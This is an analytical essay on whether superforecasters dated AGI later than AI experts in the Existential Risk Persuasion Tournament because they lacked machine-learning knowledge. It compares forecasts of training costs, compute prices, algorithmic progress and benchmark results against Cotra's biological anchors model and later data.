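# The charge that superforecasters lack technical familiarity with machine learning

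## Superforecasters, AI experts and the charge of technical ignorance

Superforecasters are people formally recognized for unusually accurate predictions, either in the forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015 or on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They are generalists with good records across many subjects, mostly political or economic, and they need no special knowledge of any one. In 2022 a group of them estimated when "advanced AI" would arrive, and their typical estimate was 14 years later than that of the AI specialists who answered the same question.

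Some critics explain this gap by saying that superforecasters know too little about machine learning, the method of training programs on data that underlies modern AI, to see how fast it is improving. Defenders reply that specialists are too close to their subject and expect too much of it. The dispute is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Studies define AGI differently, and the definition considerably affects the forecast dates.

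### How a superforecaster earns the title

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, set five teams and a control group to work on the same questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of online volunteers. Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them together in teams for the following year. About 70% kept the status from one year to the next, more than luck alone would produce. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, later added people with strong records on Good Judgment Open to the superforecasters.

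IARPA posed roughly 100 to 150 questions a year, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). Most were about geopolitics, with answers due in more than a month but less than a year. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers favoured questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%, which excluded trivially easy ones.

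The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For each possible outcome of a question, the score takes the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it did not) and squares it. These squares are summed for each question, and the sums are averaged over questions. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not. In the tournament's second year, a forecaster who gave even odds on everything would have scored about 0.53, and the best superforecaster scored 0.14. Over all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

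That is a strong record on a particular kind of question. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out, but much less so at five, ten or twenty. An AGI forecast may span several decades. The project's best forecasters scored higher than their fellow volunteers on political knowledge as well as on intelligence, so knowing the subject went along with accuracy even among people who weren't selected for that knowledge. A critic can fairly ask what the equivalent of political knowledge is for machine learning. Yet looking for comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things have happened before, was the only technique in the project's training course that had a significant positive correlation with accuracy when forecasters reported using it. This takes no technical training, but forecasters do have to choose a class. In AI that choice matters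 a great deal, because the history of predictions about AI, many of which were far too early, suggests very different dates from the recent trend in what AI systems can do.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 14-year gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, along with many nearer-term developments. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute's own figures of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts are more credible. About 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, which would be nearly all of a group of 80, even though about a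 fifth of the superforecasters had dropped out.

Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for further debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts. Each team wrote a summary of its members' reasons, and there were prizes for reasons that helped others to forecast better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate biological risks, gives the number of questions as 59.

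Many of the questions will have no answer for decades, so the organisers could not wait to compute Brier scores. For these they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed for topics where feedback on accuracy comes slowly or never. Each forecaster gives a probability and also predicts what other forecasters will say. The organisers can score the second prediction as soon as the other answers are in. A forecaster who expects the others to be careful should do best by working out what a careful person would conclude. But if a whole group shares a mistake, a participant who predicts that mistake correctly still gets full marks, so good reciprocal scores cannot show that a group has the technical knowledge its critics say it lacks.

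The experts in the XPT were also an unusual sample. Analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute sorted applicants by publications and work history, and an "AI expert" was someone whose work dealt with AI, whether in policy, risk analysis or machine learning research. In the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and the discussion beneath it, readers of the full report note that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed to the end may well differ from AI specialists in general in how soon they expect AGI, for reasons unrelated to technical skill.

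Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

### The dates that started the argument

Two XPT questions were about the arrival of very capable AI. One asked in what year a single publicly known system would meet four conditions: reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those employers set in interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play. The other asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The table gives the median answers that Hadshar reports.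 The column for all experts includes the AI experts.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

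Critics like to quote the 1% and the 9%, but the 9% is the median of only five people's answers. Another question shows how fragile a median from so few people can be. In the XPT, five AI experts gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts, including the same five, answered the same question, and their median was 5%. The superforecasters' median, based on far more answers, went from 2.75% to 3%. The settings differed, since survey participants had no incentive to be accurate and did not discuss the survey with one another. But ChatGPT came out while the survey was under way, and one would expect that to raise the experts' median.

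The AI experts did not agree among themselves either. The spread of their forecast dates for advanced AI grew by 35% over the tournament, while the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%. On the Bostrom question, the AI experts' spread roughly tripled.

The wording of a question also affects these forecasts. The survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply and fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. On that definition, the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, though during the tournament they had given a roughly 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at even odds or better, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, which is nearly the same claim. The experts were just as inconsistent (36% and 61%). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting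 and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that framing alone can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

That is about the size of the XPT gap. Both groups read the same question, so its wording doesn't account for the gap. But the superforecasters' date of 2060 was for four specific feats, so it is a poor guide to when they expected AGI in any fuller sense. Their survey answers imply a much later date.

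It also matters which experts the superforecasters are compared with. AI researchers surveyed between 2017 and 2019 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by dates ranging from 2060 to 2068, according to Hadshar's list. Sarma and colleagues report that the equivalent date in surveys of AI researchers was about 2060 in 2022, the year of the XPT, and 2047 a year later. The survey questions were about machines that outdo people at every task, a harder target than the XPT's four feats, so on a like-for-like question the researchers would probably have given earlier dates than the superforecasters. Still, large samples of people who certainly understood machine learning gave dates around 2060 at the time and revised them sharply within a year, so a lack of technical training does not explain why those dates were late.

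### The charge and the counter-charge

The best-known statement of the charge is in Scott Alexander's 2023 review of the XPT on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander first considers and rejects simpler explanations, such as bad incentives or stupidity. He points out that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where good historical data existed, as with global warming or World Health Organization declarations of health emergencies, but disagreed about things that had never happened. He then quotes Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of the others: "I didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning."

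McCluskey's remark covers the experts he met as well as the superforecasters, which makes it harder to treat the XPT as a contest between the ignorant and the informed. He argues that a person who learns about AI "from news headlines, or from laymen-oriented academic reports" will see 75 years of hype and expect more of it. Alexander more bluntly calls the objections McCluskey heard "the same dumb arguments as all the other people I roll my eyes at."

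In rationales that Hadshar quotes at length, the teams made the counter-charge that AI experts tend to be too optimistic. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" in the past and that readers should discount them accordingly. Another mentioned "the optimism that experts in a field typically have" about the speed of developments. The teams' examples included the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

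McCluskey accepts the history but thinks it stopped being a good guide, because by 2022 the AI industry had gone from overstating its progress to understating it. So the two sides disagree about whether a long run of failed predictions is still good evidence about the next one. Technical knowledge could help with that question only if it lets a person see that something has changed. Both charges could also be true. Superforecasters may have dated AGI too late through ignorance, and the experts may have dated it too early through enthusiasm. The 14-year gap between their dates means that at least one group is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

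### What a forecaster would need to know

Most of the knowledge at issue concerns a few quantities and how they have changed over time, so it is less specialized than the word "technical" suggests.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers can get more compute by spending more, and each dollar buys more as chips improve.

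A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and amount of training data. A simple version is L = E + kC^(−a), where L is the error on the training task (for a language model, predicting the next piece of text), C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants estimated from experiments. If a were 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%, and each further tenfold increase would cut the remainder by the same proportion. Sarma and colleagues count the empirical regularity of scaling laws among the inputs to AGI forecasts that carry a real predictive signal. But the formula does not show which abilities appear at which level of error, and the fit may not hold outside the range in which researchers have tested it.

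Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Better training methods have the same effect as more hardware, so forecasters often multiply the gains from each into a single figure, effective compute. If physical compute grows tenfold and methods become four times as efficient, effective compute grows fortyfold. Someone who follows chip prices but ignores methods would underestimate the growth by a factor of four.

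A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers. Two that recur in the XPT are MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Benchmarks make capability measurable and therefore easy to forecast, but leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Test questions also sometimes leak into training data, which inflates the scores.

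### The charge in five steps

With these terms the complaint about technical ignorance becomes a causal chain, and each link is open to a test of its own.

1. Generalists know less about machine learning than AI experts do. This is likely on average, but the labels are a crude proxy. McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. A proper test needs a measure of each person's background.

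2. Because they know less, generalists underestimate the inputs to AI progress, which are compute, the money that buys it, and better algorithms. Forecasts of these quantities can resolve within a few years.

3. Because they underestimate the inputs, they underestimate what AI systems will be able to do. On the first XPT benchmark questions to resolve, both groups had expected too little and the superforecasters less than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That fits the charge, but a forecaster could also get the inputs right and go wrong by doubting that scaling laws would hold.

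4. Because they underestimate capabilities, they date AGI too late. No direct check is possible yet, and the Bostrom question first resolves in 2030. The link could also fail. A person may forecast benchmark scores perfectly well and regard them as evidence of narrow skill, and McCluskey himself suspects that much of the XPT disagreement was of this kind.

5. People who know more about machine learning avoid these errors. Everything else in the charge could be true and this could still be false. If specialists miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, then something other than ignorance is at work, and teaching superforecasters about scaling laws would do little for their dates.

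## Forecasts of compute, spending and algorithmic progress

Three XPT questions bear on the second step in the argument, the claim that generalists underestimate the inputs to AI progress. One asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another asked for the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power at the same dates. The third asked how efficiently developers could train an image classifier by the end of 2024 and 2030. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

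*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the superforecasters' answers with the assumptions of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 model of when AI might transform the economy, known as biological anchors, became the standard reference on the subject. Cotra knew the technical literature, so if the charge is right, she should have avoided the superforecasters' mistakes.

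### The cost of the largest training run

The cost of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, here includes only compute, not salaries or earlier experiments. Each superforecaster gave a best guess and a range. A typical superforecaster saw only a 5% chance that the cost would exceed the 95th percentile in the table. The 2050 figures follow from the growth rates Hadshar calculated for 2024 to 2050.

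| By the end of | Median forecast | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35 million | $70 million |
| 2030 | $100 million | $250 million |
| 2050 | about $300 million | about $1 billion |

Cotra had assumed a central figure of $1 billion by 2025, about the same as the superforecasters' high-end figure for 2050.

AI companies seldom publish what a training run costs, so the best figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million on GPT-4 by August 2022. If that is right, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million, more than both the superforecasters' median for 2050 and their 95th percentile for 2030. Against that estimate, the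 superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was too low by a factor of about eleven, and Cotra's for 2025 was too high by a factor of two and a half.

The gap will probably widen. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. Much of that would pay for data centres that serve many purposes, so a single training run would cost less. But even 1% of $200 billion is $2 billion, twenty times the superforecasters' median forecast for 2030.

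Critics have sometimes made these forecasts look worse than they were. Hadshar's growth rate, a doubling every 8.4 years, is an average over 26 years. Applied from 2024, it gives about $57 million for 2030, but the superforecasters said $100 million. One critic calculated in this way that even the most aggressive of them expected a run costing only $140 million in 2032. He corrected himself when someone from the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that their 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million, though he still thought that too low. The stated medians imply that costs would double about every four years until 2030 and then only about every twelve or thirteen years.

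Some of the evidence available in 2022 supported the superforecasters. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One XPT team calculated that on this trend the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had cost about $4.6 million. Another team observed that published training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Outsiders did not know what GPT-4 had cost, but they knew that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, which should have strongly suggested that OpenAI could afford much larger runs.

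At least one team also knew the recent technical literature. It cited research on Chinchilla, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The team inferred that a shortage of data would keep models small and that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". The research finding was correct, but the team drew the wrong conclusion about spending from it. More knowledge of machine learning would not obviously have helped, because the team didn't know how much companies were prepared to spend.

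The XPT's experts did only slightly better on this question. They lowered their forecasts during the debates and ended with a median of $60 million for 2024. That figure includes experts in other risks, because only five to seven of the experts were AI specialists, too few for a separate comparison. For spending after 2024, the middle of their range was also far below recent growth.

Cotra erred in the opposite direction. In 2020 she thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. No published model came close to either figure. But she expected companies to keep their most expensive models private, and those models to cost two to eight times as much as the public ones, so outsiders cannot rule out that she was right. In 2022 she became less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025, because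 a stock market fall had hit technology companies hard.

### The price of computing and the efficiency of training

The superforecasters' median forecast for the price of computing at the end of 2024 converts to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra's revised 2022 forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸, about five times as high. By 2023 Epoch's estimate was about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which was very close to Cotra's forecast and outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

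Hadshar thinks most of this gap comes from the wording of the question. The XPT asked for the retail price of a chip at its release, while Cotra allowed for large companies paying a half or a third of that. But some superforecasters also got current prices wrong. According to one team's summary, five of its eight forecasters had "used faulty data". Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question referred them to, and so predicted future prices worse than those already available.

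This is the clearest case in the XPT of the ignorance that critics describe. But the forecasters didn't know a price, which they could have found in an afternoon without learning how a neural network works.

The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, and Cotra expected it to halve every 2.5 years from 2025. Over 26 years, the first rate makes compute about 80 times cheaper and the second about 1,350 times cheaper. The difference depends largely on whether new technologies, such as chips that compute with light, replace today's silicon. Some XPT teams mentioned these technologies but gave them less weight than Cotra did. She called her price forecasts the least robust in her report, especially after 2040, and it is too early to score either forecast.

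The efficiency question used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image classifiers. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the training compute needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, a program from 2012, had fallen by a factor of about 44 by 2019, halving roughly every 16 months. XPT participants predicted what that factor would become.

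One team extended the trend and got 382 by the end of 2024 and 9,768 by the end of 2030, a rise of about 26-fold. The superforecasters' medians imply a rise of about 13-fold over the same period, with the compute requirement halving every 1.6 years, so the typical superforecaster expected progress to slow. Some argued that researchers now cared more about size than efficiency, and others argued that such fast improvement rarely lasts.

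Yet Cotra's model assumed even slower progress, with the compute requirement halving every two to three and a half years. That is an efficiency gain of 22% to 41% a year, whereas the superforecasters expected about 54%. Epoch later estimated that the requirement for image classifiers halved about every nine months. This was faster than either forecast, so the superforecasters, though generalists, came closer than the technically informed Cotra.

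The comparison is loose because the superforecasters were asked about one well-defined task, which researchers can optimize directly, and only up to 2030. Cotra was estimating progress towards AI that could transform the economy, over 75 years. She had good reasons to expect that progress to be slower, but it turned out to be faster.

### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra's model shows how errors in these inputs lead to errors in the forecast date. It estimates in five steps when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

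1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. Her anchors were all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, the computation in one human childhood and youth, the computing power of the human brain, and the amount of information in the human genome. She worked out the brain anchor in several versions, depending on whether the AI would have to plan over seconds or over much longer periods. She then gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability distribution over amounts of FLOP.

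2. Estimate how much someone would pay for a single training run. Cotra started from $1 billion in 2025. She reasoned that by 2040 a company might spend hundreds of billions on a project to build transformative AI, of which about $100 billion would go on the final run. After that, spending would grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She took that limit from the costs of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

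3. Estimate how much compute a dollar will buy in each year.

4. Estimate how far better algorithms will have reduced the compute requirement since 2020.

5. For each year, multiply the money by the compute per dollar and by the gain in efficiency. The result is the effective compute of the largest affordable run. The probability for that year is the share of the distribution from step 1 that lies at or below this amount.

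Effective compute in year t is E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t), where S is spending in dollars, H is FLOP per dollar and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. The probability that the necessary compute is affordable by year t is F(E(t)), where F(x) is the probability that the compute required is no more than x.

Cotra's figures for 2025 imply that the largest training run would use 10⁹ × 3.8 × 10¹⁸ = 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, before any gains from better algorithms. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 imply about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 150 times less. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP.

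The model estimates the probability that the compute is affordable, which differs from the probability that transformative AI exists. Hadshar reports that Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by 2030, understated it by 2100 and was about right for 2050.

### The model with the XPT's numbers

Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution from step 1, which the XPT had not asked about, and replaced her other inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts wherever the XPT had a suitable question. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) did the same with Epoch's newer Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. The model's default inputs extend historical trends, and Epoch did not present the results as its staff's considered view.

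| Model and inputs | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Cotra's inputs | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' medians | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' most aggressive inputs | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' most conservative inputs | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |
| Direct Approach, Epoch's inputs | 70% | 80% | 2036 |
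| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | 38% | 66% | 2065 |
| Direct Approach, all XPT experts' inputs | 49% | 74% | 2052 |

The aggressive and conservative rows use the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges. The 2050 date in the first row was Cotra's overall judgement in 2020. In 2022 she updated the model and moved her median to 2040, so the gap between 2090 and 2040 also includes the change in her own view.

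Spending growth after 2025 makes the most difference in Cotra's model, followed by the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Cotra's reasoning allowed for a $100 billion training run in 2040, while the superforecasters' median was about $300 million even in 2050. Their faster algorithmic progress could not make up for the lower spending. Spending growth also matters most in the Direct Approach, where Epoch's input was 34% to 91% a year and the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%.

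Algorithmic progress comes a close second in the Direct Approach, and there the superforecasters' numbers delay the result. Their ImageNet forecasts imply faster progress than Cotra assumed but slower progress than Epoch assumed. Epoch's 2023 assumptions rest on research published after the XPT closed in October 2022, so part of the disagreement comes from the difference in dates.

The replacement matters a great deal to someone who shares Cotra's view of how much compute transformative AI needs. It matters much less to someone who thinks the requirement is far lower, because if it is low enough, even $100 million runs would be compatible with an early date. A forecaster's belief about the requirement can move the estimated date by decades, but the XPT collected no forecasts on several inputs, most notably this one.

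The exercise also shows that the superforecasters' low inputs can explain only part of their long timelines. With those inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2070, and the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by then. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070. The survey's definition was very demanding, requiring a year in which the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. But even the 13% chance they gave AGI by 2070 is far below either model's estimate.

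Replacing the inputs in Epoch's model with the superforecasters' lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2070 from 76% to 53%. The superforecasters' own forecast in the survey was 3.75%, and their views on spending and algorithms don't explain that further drop. The experts show the same pattern, with 65% from the model using their inputs and 16% from the survey. Most of the gap between superforecasters and the models must come from doubts about the models themselves, such as whether enough compute would produce transformative AI at all, or whether the economy would respond so quickly.

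However, Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives a 20% probability by 2050, almost exactly the 20.5% that superforecasters gave to Bostrom affirming that AGI exists by that year. Hadshar's figures for the other dates are also fairly close. The match may well be a coincidence rather than a sign that superforecasters forecast AGI late because their inputs were low, since comments during the tournament suggest that they would not have accepted Cotra's assumptions.

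### Cotra's error about algorithms

Cotra's own date now looks too late as well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with anticipating that more compute would drive AI progress and that this progress would be smooth enough to measure. To explain why her model still put AGI in the 2050s, it draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model by Tom Davidson, which added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and with companies' plans.

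Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on the growth of spending and the price of compute, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was about 200%, meaning that efficiency triples every year. Updating Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers moves its forecast for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the ImageNet study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She also used a colleague's summary of a 2013 review of six other fields, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, arguing that researchers can't yet optimize for it directly as they can for a benchmark like ImageNet, and that a transformative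 model may need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Later research pointed the other way, although the argument is sensible. Efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for easy tasks, while many remain to be found for hard ones. By 2020, matching a 2012 image classifier was easy, and building the world's best language model was hard.

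Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components, and that many people would want to change her numbers. A blogger called Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that the forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities like the rate of algorithmic progress. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many people in the field now expect.

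This counts against the simplest form of the charge. Cotra had read the research on algorithmic progress, which few superforecasters are likely to have done, yet she chose a slower rate than the superforecasters did. Technical knowledge helped her critics find the mistake, but it did not keep her from making it, and her reason for lowering the rate was itself technical.

### Five years of compounding

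Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. An error in the growth rate of either one therefore compounds from year to year.

On Astral Codex Ten's figures, physical compute in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8 times a year. With Cotra's rate for algorithms it grows by 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.68 times. After five years the totals are:

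- 10.8⁵ ≈ 147,000 times the starting level
- 4.68⁵ ≈ 2,250 times the starting level

The first is 65 times the second. Physical compute is the same in both, so the ratio comes entirely from algorithmic progress, (3.0 ÷ 1.3)⁵. A forecaster who predicted physical compute correctly but used the wrong one of these two rates of algorithmic progress would be off by a factor of 65. At the slower rate, it would take another 2.7 years to reach the level already reached at the faster rate.

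The 65-fold gap reflects only the error about algorithms. Cotra and Davidson's other errors were smaller but in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which happens to equal Epoch's figure for physical compute alone. Epoch's figure for effective compute is 10.7-fold a year, so the gap after five years is about 230-fold.

If the superforecasters' ImageNet forecast of a 54% gain per year applied to AI in general, it would leave a gap of about 28-fold. That gap is less than half of Cotra's but still large.

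How much the growth rate affects the forecast date depends on how much more compute AGI needs. Suppose that it needs a trillion times the effective compute of the largest run in 2020, and that growth stays constant. At 10.8-fold a year, developers would reach that level in a little under 12 years, around 2032. At 4.68-fold, they would take about 18 years, until around 2038, and at 3.6-fold, until around 2042. Nobody knows the true requirement, and growth is unlikely to stay constant, but the example shows how a technically informed forecaster could be a decade late without misunderstanding anything about how AI works. Cotra's model compounded growth correctly, but one of the rates she entered was wrong.

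### How fast algorithms really improve

The threefold yearly gain is an estimate, and recent estimates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that appear to agree. Epoch found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated about threefold.

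The agreement is weaker support than it seems because the estimates do not all measure the same thing. Epoch's figure concerns the compute used to train a model. Gundlach and colleagues started from falling prices for a given level of performance, then removed the part due to cheaper hardware and tried to exclude the effect of competition between sellers. Training could become more efficient without a matching fall in the cost of using the finished model, and the reverse could also happen.

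A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The article fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including improvements that developers make after the main phase of training. The usual threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves those later improvements out.

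A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the result depends mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next model to match them then looks like a great leap in efficiency, even if its own efficiency is only normal. The commenter expects that without these two models, the method would give results close to the older estimates.

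This objection seems right for anyone who wants to forecast the most capable systems. The speed at which others catch up is useful for judging how soon a small company could copy a leading model, but it is a poor guide to how much further the leader can go. The choice of rate matters a great deal in a model like Cotra's. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies effective compute by 243, and a sixteenfold gain multiplies it by about a million. Using the higher figure would therefore produce a much earlier forecast date from the same data centres.

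Treating algorithms and hardware as separate terms to be multiplied is also a problem. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran some small experiments. The team found that the largest algorithmic improvements had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test, so researchers could not simply discover them on small models and then scale them up.

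If that holds generally, the two inputs depend on each other. A superforecaster who expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost $100 million had some reason to expect slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers would lack the means to find the best improvements. The mistake about spending would then have led to one about algorithms. Cotra, by contrast, expected high spending but still assumed slow algorithmic progress.

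## Forecasts of benchmark results

Low forecasts of compute and spending don't necessarily imply low forecasts of what AI systems can do. A forecaster might expect clever methods to make cheap training runs effective, or expect expensive runs to achieve very little. The third step in the argument therefore needs its own test, and benchmarks provide the easiest one.

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first XPT questions to resolve. By then 38 had answers, out of 172 on a count that presumably treats each target date as a separate question. Four of the answers came from well-known tests of AI:

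- In MATH, the collection of competition problems, the program has to produce the answer itself, without a list of options to choose from.
- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, has questions from high school to postgraduate level.
- QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about passages thousands of words long, so a program has to keep track of a whole story or article.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school students, who write full proofs for six problems over two days. The XPT asked in what year an AI would win a gold medal, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

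For the first three tests, participants gave a range of possible scores with probabilities attached. A forecaster's 95th percentile is the score they think the best system has only a 5% chance of beating. A curve drawn through several percentiles gives the probability of any result. If a forecaster's 75th percentile for MATH is 80% and their 95th is 90%, a top score of 88% is four fifths of the way between them, at about the 91st percentile. The forecaster therefore gave roughly a 9% chance to a score that high or higher. For the Olympiad, the equivalent figure is the forecaster's probability of a gold medal by 2025.

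The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes. "AI experts" again includes people who work on AI policy and risk as well as machine learning researchers.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

### How much worse the superforecasters did

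Both groups underestimated the results on all four tests. The QuALITY result was only slightly above the experts' central forecast, but the experts, like the superforecasters, greatly underestimated the Olympiad result.

One way to compare the errors is to measure how far each result was above a group's central forecast. If the forecasts followed a normal distribution, a result with a 9.3% chance would be about 1.3 standard deviations above the centre, and one with a 21.4% chance about 0.8. Averaged over the four tests, the results were about 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' centre and 0.75 above the experts'. These figures are rough, since a score that can't exceed 100% doesn't follow a normal distribution. But the errors look much more like an underestimate shared by both groups, about twice as large among the superforecasters, than an error that only generalists made.

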